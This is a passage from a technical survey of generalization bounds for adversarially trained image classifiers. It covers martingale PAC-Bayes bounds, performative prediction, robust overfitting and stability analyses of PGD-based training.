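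A path prior can use the same split. *Generalization Bounds for Gradient Methods via Discrete and Continuous Prior* (2022) uses the same noisy training procedure, run on only part of the sample, as its prior. Negrea and colleagues also forecast each gradient from a subset of the data. In their experiments, the squared forecast errors were 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradients.

If reductions of that size held for adversarial training with half of 50,000 images, the KL term for 100 passes in the example above would be between about 490 and 49,000 instead of 4.9 million. Certifying with the other 25,000 images would then give a gap between 0.10 and 0.99. The forecasts of Negrea and colleagues work best when the subset contains all but one of the examples, which suits their average bounds but would leave only one example for a PAC-Bayes certificate.

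## Sequential bounds for attacks that change every round

Information learned by an attacker need not add to the KL term if the attacker sees each example before it is used for any training. Suppose the examples arrive one at a time and each attack uses only what was learned from earlier examples. The attacked losses are then not independent, because each example affects the attacks on all later ones, but they keep a weaker property that can replace independence in the proof.

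### Fair games and martingales

A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. An example is the total winnings of a gambler who bets on tosses of a fair coin and may choose each stake after seeing all the earlier tosses. The gains on different tosses can depend on each other, since a loss may lead the gambler to raise the next stake. But each gain has mean zero given the past, because the gambler sets the stake before the coin is tossed. Gains with this property are called martingale differences.

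The game stays fair only if the stake is determined by earlier rounds alone. A gambler who bets after seeing the coin land can win every time. In adversarial training, the attack corresponds to the stake and a fresh example to the toss. The attacker may look at the example while perturbing it, as PGD does, but the rule that turns examples into perturbations must be fixed before the example is drawn.

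### One pass through the data

Consider adversarial training that uses each of $n$ examples once. Round $t$ goes as follows:

1. Settle an attack $\omega_t$ using anything from rounds 1 to $t-1$, such as the current weights, the earlier images or a substitute network trained on them.
2. Draw a fresh example $z_t$ from $D$.
3. Perturb it with $\omega_t$ and store the result.
4. Update the weights on the perturbed example.

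Let $\ell_t(h)$ be the loss of a hypothesis $h$ on the perturbed example, and let $R_t(h)$ be its expected value given the earlier rounds. Since $z_t$ is independent of those rounds, $R_t(h)$ is the attack-specific risk of $h$ under $\omega_t$. For a fixed $h$, the difference

$$X_t(h) = R_t(h) - \ell_t(h)$$

has mean zero given the past, so it is a martingale difference.

Given the past, $X_t(h)$ also stays within an interval of length 1, because the loss lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's lemma says that the average of $e^{\lambda X}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ for any such variable with mean zero. Now define

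$$M_t(h) = \exp\Big(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{t} X_i(h) - \frac{t\lambda^2}{8}\Big).$$

Each round multiplies this quantity by a factor whose mean, given the past, is at most 1. It starts at 1, so its mean after $n$ rounds is still at most 1. This replaces the bound of $2\sqrt m$ on the exponential moment, which required independent losses. The other steps are the same as before: average over the prior $P$, exchange the two averages, apply Markov's inequality and change measure from $P$ to $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

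$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\big[R_t(h)-\ell_t(h)\big]\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{\lambda n}+\frac{\lambda}{8}.$$

For $n=50{,}000$, a KL term of 2,500 and $\delta=0.05$, the best $\lambda$ is 0.633 and the average gap is at most 0.158. The bound for independent data is the same to three decimals, so letting the attack depend on every earlier example does not loosen the bound here.

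The trainer must choose $\lambda$ before seeing the data, which means guessing the KL term. A moderately wrong guess loosens the bound only slightly. If the KL term turns out to be 5,000, the bound on the gap is 0.237, while the best $\lambda$ would have given 0.224.

To evaluate the bound, the trainer draws networks from the final $Q$ and scores them on the images stored in step 3. The bound remains valid even if $Q$ was trained on those images for many epochs, because it holds for every posterior simultaneously.

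### From a fixed prior to changing ones

Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues (2011) proved a two-sided bound of this form in *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales*, with $\ln(2/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(1/\delta)$. They had reinforcement learning in mind, where a learner's earlier choices determine what data it sees next. To avoid guessing the KL term, they fix a grid of values for $\lambda$ in advance and choose among them afterwards, which loosens the bound slightly. With neighbouring values 5% apart, their formula gives a gap of 0.164 in the running example.

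They also carry the kl form over to martingales, but only if each hypothesis has the same risk in every round. Attacks that change violate this condition. But a slightly different exponential gives a bound that is nearly as tight. For a loss between 0 and 1, $e^{-\lambda\ell}$ is at most $1-(1-e^{-\lambda})\ell$. Using this inequality instead of Hoeffding's lemma leads to

$$\bar R(Q)\;\le\;\frac{1-\exp\Big(-\lambda \hat R(Q)-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\Big)}{1-e^{-\lambda}},$$

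where $\bar R(Q)$ and $\hat R(Q)$ are the risk and the observed loss, averaged over rounds and over $Q$. At an observed error of 5% and $\lambda=1.2$, the bound is 14.9%, compared with 20.8% from the simpler formula. Olivier Catoni proved a bound of this shape for independent data in 2007, and Chugg and colleagues list it among the results that their martingale method recovers.

Both bounds above use the same prior throughout. *Online PAC-Bayes Learning* (Haddouche and Guedj, 2022) instead gives each round $t$ its own prior $P_t$, which may depend on all earlier rounds, and its own posterior $Q_t$. The three approaches compare as follows.

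| | Prior | Posteriors covered | Number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldin and colleagues | fixed before round 1 | all at once | fixed in advance |
| Haddouche and Guedj | may change, using earlier rounds | one sequence, from a procedure fixed in advance | fixed in advance |
| Chugg and colleagues | fixed before round 1 | all at once | may depend on the data |

For losses between 0 and 1, the bound with changing priors is

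$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q_t}\big[R_t(h)-\ell_t(h)\big]\;\le\;\frac{\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t)+\ln\frac1\delta}{\lambda n}+\frac\lambda2.$$

The last term could be $\lambda/8$, since Hoeffding's lemma gives a constant four times smaller than the paper's. A more serious problem is that the KL terms add up over rounds. If a trainer used the same $P$ and $Q$ throughout, the full KL term of 2,500 would count in each of the 50,000 rounds. For a gap of 0.158, the KL term can average at most about 0.05 per round, even with the smaller constant. The bound therefore suits training that moves the posterior only slightly at each step, whereas the recursive priors of Wu and colleagues change only a few times, between large chunks of data.

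Haddouche and Guedj compare their result with a simpler method, which applies an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound to each example separately and combines the results with a union bound. That would add $\ln(n/\delta)$ in every round, or 13.8 in the running example. With their constant, the bound on the average gap would be at least 5, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

### Scoring each model before it trains on the example

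The KL terms disappear altogether if $Q_t$ depends only on earlier rounds, because $Q_t$ can then serve as its own prior. In an adversarial training loop, this means scoring the current model on the new example under attack, and only then updating the weights. With the smaller constant, Haddouche and Guedj's bound becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q_t}R_t(h)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q_t}\ell_t(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

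which adds only 0.0055 for 50,000 examples. Their own constant doubles this to 0.011.

This bound even allows attacks on the posterior as a whole. The centre of $Q_t$ depends only on earlier examples, so the attacker may run PGD against it or against the majority vote under $Q_t$, neither of which the standard theorem allows.

The guarantee covers the average error of $n$ models, each facing the attack from its own round, and the early models are poor. Scoring only the later rounds can reduce the bound, provided the trainer chooses the starting round in advance. Suppose the attacked error averages 60% over the whole stream but 50% over the last 10,000 rounds. The bound is then 60.5% for the whole stream and 51.2% for the last 10,000 rounds. If the model and the attack stay fixed during those rounds, the calculation is the same as for an ordinary held-out test.

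The bound on the average can serve as a guarantee for a deployable predictor that stores the checkpoints and picks one at random for each input. The risk of this mixture equals the average risk over rounds when each checkpoint faces the attack prepared for it. But the bound does not certify the last checkpoint on its own.

### Deciding when to stop

People training a model often stop when the error under attack looks low enough. The number of rounds then depends on the data, so a bound for a fixed $n$ does not apply. *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (2020) contains an early PAC-Bayes inequality that holds for all sample sizes at once, derived from the guarantee of an online learning algorithm. Chugg and colleagues later gave a general method for obtaining such time-uniform bounds.

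Their method replaces Markov's inequality with Ville's inequality. If a positive process starts at 1 and its expected next value never exceeds its present one, the probability that it *ever* reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Markov's inequality gives the same probability for a single round only. The average of $M_t(h)$ over the prior is a process of this kind, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every $t$ and every $Q$ at once:

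$$\text{average gap after } t \text{ rounds}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{\lambda t}+\frac\lambda8.$$

Making the bound hold for every $t$ simultaneously does not change its value at $t=n$. With $\lambda=0.633$ and a KL term of 2,500, the bound is 0.237 after 25,000 rounds, 0.158 after 50,000 and 0.119 after 100,000. It never falls below 0.079, because $\lambda$ is tuned to one sample size. Making the kl bounds time-uniform loosens them slightly, by at most a constant factor and a term that grows like $\ln\ln t$.

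The bounds above assume losses between 0 and 1. A 2023 result by Haddouche and Guedj also covers unbounded losses at all times, but according to Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, it goes back to a prior that does not depend on the sample.

Balsubramani (2026), in *Information on trajectories*, calculates the exact slack in these inequalities. The change of measure from $P$ to $Q$ introduces slack equal to a KL divergence between $Q$ and a reweighted version of the prior. In the one-pass bound, the reweighting favours hypotheses whose observed loss most understates their risk, so the step is tight only for a posterior that overfits in this way. Nobody can compute the slack in practice, because it depends on the unknown risks.

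Balsubramani also studies what happens when someone picks the round in hindsight. The mean of a process like $M_t$ is at most 1 at a stopping time, which depends only on what has happened so far, but it can grow without limit at the process's peak, which is known only afterwards. Balsubramani calls the logarithm of the mean at the peak a "peeking penalty". In one simulated example, this penalty passed 3.0 by step 197, which made it as large as the entire $\ln(1/\delta)$ term for $\delta=0.05$. A bound based on Markov's inequality would have to include the penalty. Ville's inequality avoids it by covering all rounds together, so a trainer with a time-uniform bound may look back over a run and report the round with the best value.

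### Why a second pass breaks the argument

The sequential argument fails once training reuses an image. The martingale inequality still holds, but $R_t(h)$, the expected loss given the past, no longer measures the loss on new images. On a second pass in the same order, the past determines the next example, so its expected loss equals its actual loss, the difference $X_t(h)$ is zero, and the inequality compares the training error with itself. If the trainer instead draws images at random from the training set, $R_t(h)$ is an average over the training images.

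The attacker with the list shows how far the formula's bound can fall below the true error. Suppose this attacker adds each of 50,000 examples to its list after the first encounter, leaves inputs on the list alone and flips the prediction on all others. The error rate is 100% on the first pass, when every example is new, and 0% on the second, when every example is on the list. The observed error over both passes is 50%, and with a KL term of 0 the formula gives a bound of 50.4%, but the true error on a new example is 100% in every round.

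Training can still continue for more passes if the certificate uses only the images stored during the first pass. But those images come from attacks on a network that had trained on each image at most once, so they may be weak against the finished network.

### Attacks met along the way and attacks on the final model

Even in a single pass, the bound covers only the average risk over the attacks $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_n$. An attacker could do nothing for 50,000 rounds and then flip every prediction of the finished model. The average risk over those rounds would be the clean risk, and the bound on it would still hold. A bound on the risk under the next attack requires a limit on how much that attack can differ from the earlier ones.

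The theory of performative prediction offers a way to state such a limit. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced it in 2020 to study predictions that change the data they are about. A bank's credit model, for example, influences what applicants report about themselves. The theory's central object is the distribution map $\mathcal D(\cdot)$, which takes a model's weights $w$ to the distribution of examples $\mathcal D(w)$ that results from deploying the model. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) describes adversarial examples as a special case in which $\mathcal D(w)$ is the induced distribution of perturbed examples.

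The decoupled performative risk $R(w,w')$ is the expected loss of the model $w$ on data from $\mathcal D(w')$. For an attack, it is the loss of one network on adversarial examples made for another. The performative risk of $w$ is $R(w,w)$, its loss on the data it induces. If the attack in round $t$ targets the weights $w_t$, the one-pass bound controls the average of $R(w,w_t)$ over the rounds, while a user of the final model cares about $R(w,w)$.

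The usual way to connect the two is a sensitivity condition, which Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, state as

$$W_1\big(\mathcal D(w),\mathcal D(w')\big)\;\le\;s\,\|w-w'\|.$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. A small $s$ means that similar models induce similar data. Suppose also that moving an example by some distance changes the loss by at most $L$ times that distance. Pairing the examples of the two distributions in the cheapest way then gives the transfer inequality

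$$\big|R(w,w)-R(w,w')\big|\;\le\;L\,s\,\|w-w'\|.$$

Applying it in every round and averaging over $Q$ turns the one-pass bound into a bound on the performative risk:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}R(w,w)\;\le\;\hat R(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{\lambda n}+\frac\lambda8+\frac{Ls}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\|w-w_t\|.$$

The new term increases with the distance between the final weights and those attacked during training. With $L=1$ and $s=0.1$, an average distance of 0.5 adds 0.05 to the bound. The 0-1 loss has no finite $L$ because it jumps when a prediction flips, so the bound has to use a smoother loss that upper-bounds it.

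In the linear model from earlier, the worst perturbation has length 0.5 and follows the direction of the weights, so the sensitivity condition holds with $s=0.5/5=0.1$ for weight vectors of length at least 5. Changing the weights from $(3,4)$ to $(4,3)$ moves them by 1.41 and the perturbation by 0.141. The score changes by up to 5 times the distance an input moves, so the transfer inequality allows the damage to the score to change by 0.71. The actual difference, calculated earlier, is 0.1. The inequality is far too pessimistic here because it doesn't account for how slowly damage changes near the worst perturbation.

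Large networks pose another difficulty because a network drawn from a Gaussian $Q$ differs from the centre of $Q$ in every weight. The distance between them is about $\sigma\sqrt d$ for $d$ weights with noise $\sigma$. With 4.8 million weights and $\sigma=0.01$, that is about 22, not counting any movement during training. PGD may also have no useful value of $s$, because its perturbations can change abruptly.

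### What can be learned when the data respond to the model

Kirev and colleagues consider a learner who has a sample from the original distribution and must find a classifier with nearly the lowest performative risk in its class. They state that this is impossible if the shifted distribution is arbitrary, and support this with a lower bound for shifts in which the probability of each label changes linearly and depends on the prediction. If the learner knows the parameters of the shift only to within intervals of total length 0.2, then for any learning algorithm there is a case where its risk exceeds the best possible by at least 0.05, with probability at least one half. More data do not help, because the sample contains no information about how the distribution will shift in response to the classifier.

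For a fully known linear shift, they prove that every class learnable in the ordinary sense remains learnable. They extend this to some changes in the inputs, provided no example becomes more than a fixed number of times as likely as before. Adversarial attacks usually violate that condition. In the example with two numbers, the label $+1$ never occurs with $v=-0.01$ in clean data, but the attack makes that combination common.

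Robust learning is still possible when the trainer can run the attack, because the trainer can then compute attacked losses directly. The impossibility result concerns attackers whose behaviour nobody can simulate. Learning against them requires either an assumption about how they respond or a bound on the worst case.

Another line of work aims for stability. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it induces, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. If the loss is strongly convex in the weights and the data's sensitivity to the model is low enough, repeated retraining converges to a stable model. Lee and Zrnic relax the sensitivity condition for settings where part of the data doesn't depend on the model. If that part is always at least three quarters of the data, the permitted sensitivity is four times as high, but retraining then has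 to track changes in the data that the model doesn't cause.

Without such conditions, a stable model may not exist. Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. If the model is retrained on the latest outcome each round, its prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem by choosing at random among models. They run an online algorithm with low regret, meaning that its total loss is not much above that of the best single model in hindsight. In each round, the algorithm receives one example from the distribution that its current model induces. The same martingale argument as in the one-pass bound shows that the uniform mixture over all its models is approximately stable, with an error equal to the average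 regret. The proof places no condition on the distribution map, which can be discontinuous. In the example above, retraining on all past outcomes keeps the later predictions at or just below one half, and the resulting mixture is stable.

The theorem needs a low-regret algorithm, and the standard ones require a loss that is convex in the weights, which a neural network's loss is not. The example with two numbers shows that this matters. Let the only available models be $h$, which predicts the sign of $v$, and its opposite $h'$. To attack $h$, the attacker flips the sign of $v$, and to attack $h'$, it leaves the input alone. Either way, the other model is always right. If the attacker sees which model was drawn, any mixture of the two is always wrong. One of them alone would have been wrong on at most half of the same inputs, so no mixture comes within 0.5 of stability.

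Stability is also a weaker property than robustness. It compares the mixture with other models on examples made to fool the mixture, not those other models. A stable mixture may still have a high risk. The bound based on scoring each model before updating it is more useful for certifying robustness, because it limits the mixture's risk directly and needs neither a convex loss nor low regret.

In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of models a learner must deploy. For convex losses, about $d\ln(1/\epsilon)$ deployments give a mixture within $\epsilon$ of stability, where $d$ is the number of weights. They also show that the average of the models in the mixture can replace it if the loss is well behaved and the data respond weakly. This reduction helps an institution that has a small model and can update it only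 a few dozen times a year. But for a network with 4.8 million weights and $\epsilon=0.01$, the formula gives about 22 million deployments, ignoring constants. Online gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, or about 10,000 here, again ignoring constants, though its guarantee also assumes a convex loss.

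## How far the attack moves when the weights move

Sequential bounds require examples that have not influenced any earlier attack, but adversarial training usually reuses the same images for a hundred or more passes. Algorithmic stability, another branch of learning theory, directly models the resulting feedback between weights and attacks and does not require a loss fixed in advance.

### Robust overfitting

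An adversarially trained network can make almost no errors on attacked training images and still misclassify many attacked test images. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described this in 2020 and called it robust overfitting. *On Robust Overfitting* (Tian and Mao, 2023) reports that test error under attack can be 44.19% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training gives about 4% error on clean test images. Robust overfitting typically begins after the trainer cuts the learning rate, which is the step size of the weight updates. From then on, training error under attack keeps falling while test error under attack rises.

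Tian and Mao investigated whether the perturbed images themselves become harder to learn from. Their induced-distribution experiments go as follows:

1. Train a network adversarially and save its weights at a series of checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint, run PGD against the saved weights on every training image and every test image, and store the results.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the perturbed training images, without any further attacks.
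4. Measure the new network's error on the perturbed test images.

| Dataset | Checkpoints compared | Error of the retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 and 120 | 3.6% → 23.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 and 120 | 19% → 48.99% |
| Ten-class subset of ImageNet | 20 and 60 | 21.65% → 38.52% |

In each case the error rose as robust overfitting set in. On MNIST, where robust overfitting did not occur, the retrained networks had low errors throughout. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced both the gap between training and test error under attack and the error of the retrained network.

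The attack does not change while the network is retrained, so the rise must come from the stored images. The induced distribution of perturbed new images may have become harder to learn, or the perturbed training images may have stopped resembling the perturbed test images because the checkpoint had trained only on the training set. Tian and Mao favour the first explanation and treat both sets as independent samples from the same distribution. This holds for the test images but not for the training images once the checkpoint has learned from them, as in the earlier example of stored perturbations.

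A cleaner test would be to train the checkpoint on half of the images, perturb the other half against it, and retrain on that half. If the error still rose, the induced distribution would have become harder. If it did not, the rise in the existing experiments would directly measure the dependence that invalidates the standard PAC-Bayes theorem. Those experiments show that the perturbations change in some way when robust overfitting begins, but not which explanation is correct or whether the change causes the overfitting.

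Tian and Mao also measured how the perturbations change during training by running PGD on each CIFAR-10 test image from 250 pairs of random starting points. As training went on, the two perturbed images in a pair ended up closer to the clean image but further from each other, because the perturbations pointed in more varied directions. They conjecture that the network bends its decision boundary to fit the training images, and that a jagged boundary sends PGD in many directions. They call the average squared distance within a pair the local dispersion, and prove a generalization bound that grows with it. As stated, however, the theorem covers a predictor chosen before the sample, and Hoeffding's inequality alone gives a smaller bound for such a predictor, so the measurements are more informative than the theorem.

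### Training twice on almost the same data

A learning algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one training example only slightly changes the trained model's expected loss on any input. Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer used uniform stability to analyse stochastic gradient descent in 2016. Their proof compares two training runs that make the same random choices, on samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example. The average gap between training and test loss is at most the largest difference between the two final models' expected losses on any input.

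Two adversarial training runs whose datasets differ in one example are identical until they reach that example. After that their weights differ, so PGD perturbs even the shared images differently, which pushes the weights further apart. Tian and Mao (2025) account for this feedback in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*. They use one map, $\pi$, to perturb images for training and another, $J$, to perturb images for evaluation. Their result applies to worst-case risk when $J$ is the worst-case attack, and to clean error after adversarial training when $J$ leaves images unchanged.

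The expansiveness of a map measures how far its output moves when the weights move:

$$q_c(J)=\sup_{(x,y)}\;\sup_{\|w-w'\|>c}\frac{\|J(x;y,w)-J(x;y,w')\|}{\|w-w'\|}.$$

It is a per-example version of the sensitivity condition in performative prediction. In the previous section's linear model, it is again at most 0.1, even for $c=0$.

In contrast, attacks that use the sign of the gradient can change abruptly when the weights barely move. Suppose one weight of a linear model changes from 0.001 to $-0.001$. The sign flips, and with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, the perturbation of that pixel moves by 0.063, about 31 times as far as the weight. Smaller changes across zero give larger ratios, so the expansiveness has no upper limit when $c=0$. Ignoring weight changes smaller than a positive $c$ keeps it finite. Two perturbed versions of an image with $d$ pixel values are at most $2b\sqrt d$ apart,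 where $b$ is the limit per pixel, so $q_c$ is at most $2b\sqrt d/c$.

The theorem assumes a smooth loss. Moving the input or the weights by one unit changes the loss by at most $L_x$ or $L_w$, and changes its gradient with respect to the weights by at most $G_x$ or $G_w$. In a training step of size $\tau$, the expected distance between the two runs grows in three ways:

- The same image gives different gradients at different weights, which multiplies the distance by up to $1+\tau G_w$.
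- The two runs perturb that image differently, which adds up to $\tau G_x q_c(\pi)$ times the distance.
- With probability $1/m$ the runs draw the example that differs, which adds up to $2\tau L_w$.

Adding this up over $T$ steps, each no larger than $1/G_w$, gives Theorem 4.2 of the paper. For any $c^*\ge0$ there is some $c>0$ for which the average gap is at most

$$\big(L_x q_{c^*}(J)+L_w\big)\,\frac{2L_w}{mG_w}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big(2+\frac{G_x\,q_c(\pi)}{G_w}\Big)^{t}\;+\;2L_x b\sqrt d\;p(c^*).$$

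Here $p(c^*)$ is the probability that the two runs end less than $c^*$ apart. If the evaluation attack has bounded expansiveness at every scale, setting $c^*=0$ removes the last term, and for a fixed number of steps the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/m$.

### Doubling at every step

The sum grows at least as fast as $2^T$. If the product of its other prefactors, excluding $1/m$, is 1, then with 50,000 images the bound exceeds 1 after 15 steps. Doubling the number of images allows one more step.

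Part of this growth comes from simplifying the formula for the largest permitted step. With smaller steps, the recursion in the proof grows more slowly. If the distance between the runs grows by 1% per step, the bound reaches 1 after about 1,090 steps, again with the other constants set to 1. That is still less than three passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, while the paper's experiments run for 200.

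The constant $c$ adds to the difficulty because it could be tiny. In the proof, it is the smallest non-zero distance that ever occurs between the two runs. For CIFAR-10 images and a limit of 8/255 per pixel, $2b\sqrt d$ is 3.48, so a $c$ of 0.001 allows a training expansiveness of almost 3,500, and the distance between the runs could grow by a factor of thousands in a single step.

When the evaluation attack uses the sign function, the last term of the bound does not vanish. Tian and Mao show that, as the sample grows, the bound approaches

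$$\Big(1-\frac{\rho_m}{B}\Big)\,2L_x b\sqrt d,$$

where $\rho_m$ is the largest expected distance between the final weights of two such runs, and $B$ is an upper limit on that distance. For CIFAR-10 this is $3.48L_x$ when $\rho_m$ is small. A loss between 0 and 1 cannot have a gap above 1, so the constant is informative only if $L_x$ is below about 0.29.

They read the formula as a sign of intrinsic difficulty because the constant rises as training becomes more stable, though they acknowledge that the true gap may still vanish. But the formula seems to reflect a weakness of the proof. If both runs always ended at the same weights, the two attacks would be identical and the gap would be zero, yet the formula would be at its maximum. This happens because the proof assumes that any two weight vectors closer than $c^*$ can produce completely different perturbations, even if the vectors are identical.

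### Replacing the sign function

Tian and Mao tested the role of expansiveness by replacing the sign of each gradient entry $g$ in PGD with $\tanh(\gamma g)$. For large $\gamma$ this is almost the sign function, and for small $\gamma$ it is a gentle curve. They also prove that the expansiveness of $K$-step PGD with a smooth function is at most

$$\nu\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\mu^i,$$

where $\mu-1$ and $\nu$ are both proportional to the attack's step size and to $\gamma$. With 10 steps of size 2/255 and the other constants equal to 1, this limit is 1.1 for $\gamma=10$, about $3\times10^9$ for $\gamma=1{,}000$ and about $10^{29}$ for $\gamma=100{,}000$. For the larger values, the cap of $2b\sqrt d/c$ applies instead.

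On CIFAR-10, networks trained with smaller $\gamma$ had smaller gaps between training and test error on clean images, under the smoothed attack used in training, and under the usual sign-based attack. Test error under the training attack began to rise after the first cut in the learning rate with $\gamma=100{,}000$, as in robust overfitting, but not with $\gamma=10$. Trends were similar on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

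The smaller gaps did not make the networks robust. Networks trained with a small $\gamma$ often failed against the sign-based attack even on their own training images. Using the raw gradient, with neither a sign nor a tanh, also kept the gap small throughout training but led to high error under the sign-based attack. A certificate adds the gap to the training error, so a method that reduces the gap by raising the training error may not improve the certificate.

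The experiment changes the attack's strength as well as its smoothness. If a gradient entry is 0.001 and $\gamma=10$, then $\tanh(\gamma g)$ is only 0.01, and ten PGD steps move the pixel by about 0.2/255 of the permitted 8/255. Such training is close to training on clean images, which is already known to give a small gap. The results agree with the theory, but separating the effect of smoothness from that of strength would require smooth attacks that move the images as far as the sign-based attack does.

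In a second experiment, Tian and Mao varied the norm used to measure the attack's step. This gives a family of attacks indexed by $p$, from changing one pixel at a time ($p=1$) to the sign step ($p=\infty$), which is the best step for a linear approximation of the loss when each pixel can change by a fixed amount. They gave the sets of allowed steps equal volume and found that nearly all attacks with $p\ge1.3$ led to gaps above 30 percentage points. They also prove a lower bound, proportional to $d^{-1/p}$, on how abruptly each step rule can respond to the gradient. For CIFAR-10, where $d=3{,}072$, the bound is 3,072 times as high at $p=\infty$ as at $p=1$. The sign-based attack was still the strongest of the family, so strength and abruptness rose together here too.

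### Other stability bounds

Earlier work tried to analyze adversarial training without tracking how the perturbation changes with the weights. In 2021, Farzan Farnia and Asuman Ozdaglar assumed that each image has a single worst perturbation that varies smoothly with the weights, which gives the same rate as clean training. Yue Xing and colleagues dropped this assumption in the same year and used a general result for non-smooth losses. Their bound does not depend on the size of the perturbations, so it is just as large when the perturbations are negligible.

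Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, found an assumption in between. The worst perturbation can jump when the weights move, but both perturbed inputs stay within $b$ of the original image, so they are at most $2b$ apart. The gradient of the worst-case loss therefore jumps by at most $2G_xb$. For losses that are convex in the weights, this leads to

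$$\text{average gap}\;\le\;L_w\Big(2G_xb+\frac{2L_w}{m}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tau_t.$$

The table shows how many steps each bound for convex losses allows before it reaches 1. All constants are 1, the step size is 0.01 and $b=0.03$.

| What the bound assumes about the attack | 50,000 images | 500,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.5 million | 25 million |
| Worst-case loss may have any kinks (ignoring constants) | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
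| Perturbation may jump by up to $2b$ | 1,666 | 1,667 |
| Expansiveness of 0.1 in training and evaluation | about 7,700 | about 10,000 |

With the $2b$ bound, ten times as much data allows one more step. Xiao and colleagues also construct losses with this kind of gradient for which the two runs separate at a rate of at least $b\sqrt T$, so under their assumption more data cannot remove all of the growth. In their explanation of robust overfitting, the extra term keeps growing with training time until it outweighs the improvement in training loss. Early stopping limits the term, and averaging the weights over the run halves the bound.

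Tian and Mao point out that this argument gives the same result for every attack, because it uses only the size of the allowed set. It cannot explain why smoother attacks led to smaller gaps. The 2022 bound for approximate attacks even gets worse as the training attack gets weaker, contrary to the tanh results.

*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) extends the 2022 bound to networks of computers that each hold some of the data and average their weights with their neighbours after every step. For $K$ computers with $N$ examples each, the bound has the same form with $m=KN$, so adding computers reduces the sampling term but leaves the perturbation term unchanged. In tests of logistic regression with ten computers and ten examples each, the gap grew with the perturbation size and with training time. It was smaller when all the computers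 exchanged weights with each other than when each worked alone, a difference the bound does not predict. The theory covers only convex losses.

Changing the training algorithm can remove the perturbation term. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a slowly moving anchor $u$ to the weights $w$. The algorithm first minimises the adversarial loss plus $\tfrac p2\|w-u\|^2$ over $w$, then moves $u$ part of the way towards the solution. For a convex loss and $p>0$, the penalty makes the minimisation strongly convex, so replacing one training example moves the exact solution by at most $2L_w/(mp)$, however abruptly the attack changes. The anchor update is a gradient step on a smooth function.

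The resulting bound shrinks with $m$ as it does for clean training, provided the algorithm solves the first problem accurately enough. The same approach works for non-convex losses if the penalty is strong enough. In experiments, the approach reduced the rise late in training in test error under attack, but a large gap between training and test accuracy remained, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the limited amount of data.

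### Following a PAC-Bayes bound through training

PAC-Bayes bounds can certify one trained network, while stability bounds only limit the average gap over many samples. However, PAC-Bayes bounds usually describe only the finished model. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) applies a PAC-Bayes bound at every stage of adversarial training. It uses the exact worst-case loss, so the theorem still holds when the attack depends on the sample. The paper models the posterior $Q_t$, the distribution of the weights at step $t$ over the random choice of batches, as a Gaussian.

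Near a reference point, they approximate the training loss by a quadratic function. Noise in the weights then raises the average loss by half the sum of $\lambda_i\sigma_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss in direction $i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of the weights in that direction. When the distribution of the weights has settled, their model gives

$$\lambda_i\sigma_i^2=\frac{\eta\,\gamma_i}{(1-\kappa)\big(2-\eta\lambda_i/(1+\kappa)\big)},$$

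where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\gamma_i$ the variance of the batch gradients in that direction, and $\kappa$ the momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next. The formula requires $\lambda_i<2(1+\kappa)/\eta$. At the usual momentum of 0.9, this limits the curvature to 38 at a learning rate of 0.1 and to 380 at 0.01.

Xu and Zhang use this to explain how robust overfitting develops on CIFAR-10. When the trainer cuts the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100, the weights fluctuate less and the test error under attack falls. The lower rate also lets training enter regions of higher curvature. Between epochs 100 and 150, the largest curvatures roughly quadrupled and the gradient noise roughly doubled. The term $\lambda_i\sigma_i^2$ grew again, and the test error rose with it. Adversarial weight perturbation, which also trains against small harmful changes to the weights,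 kept the curvature lower and reduced the overfitting.

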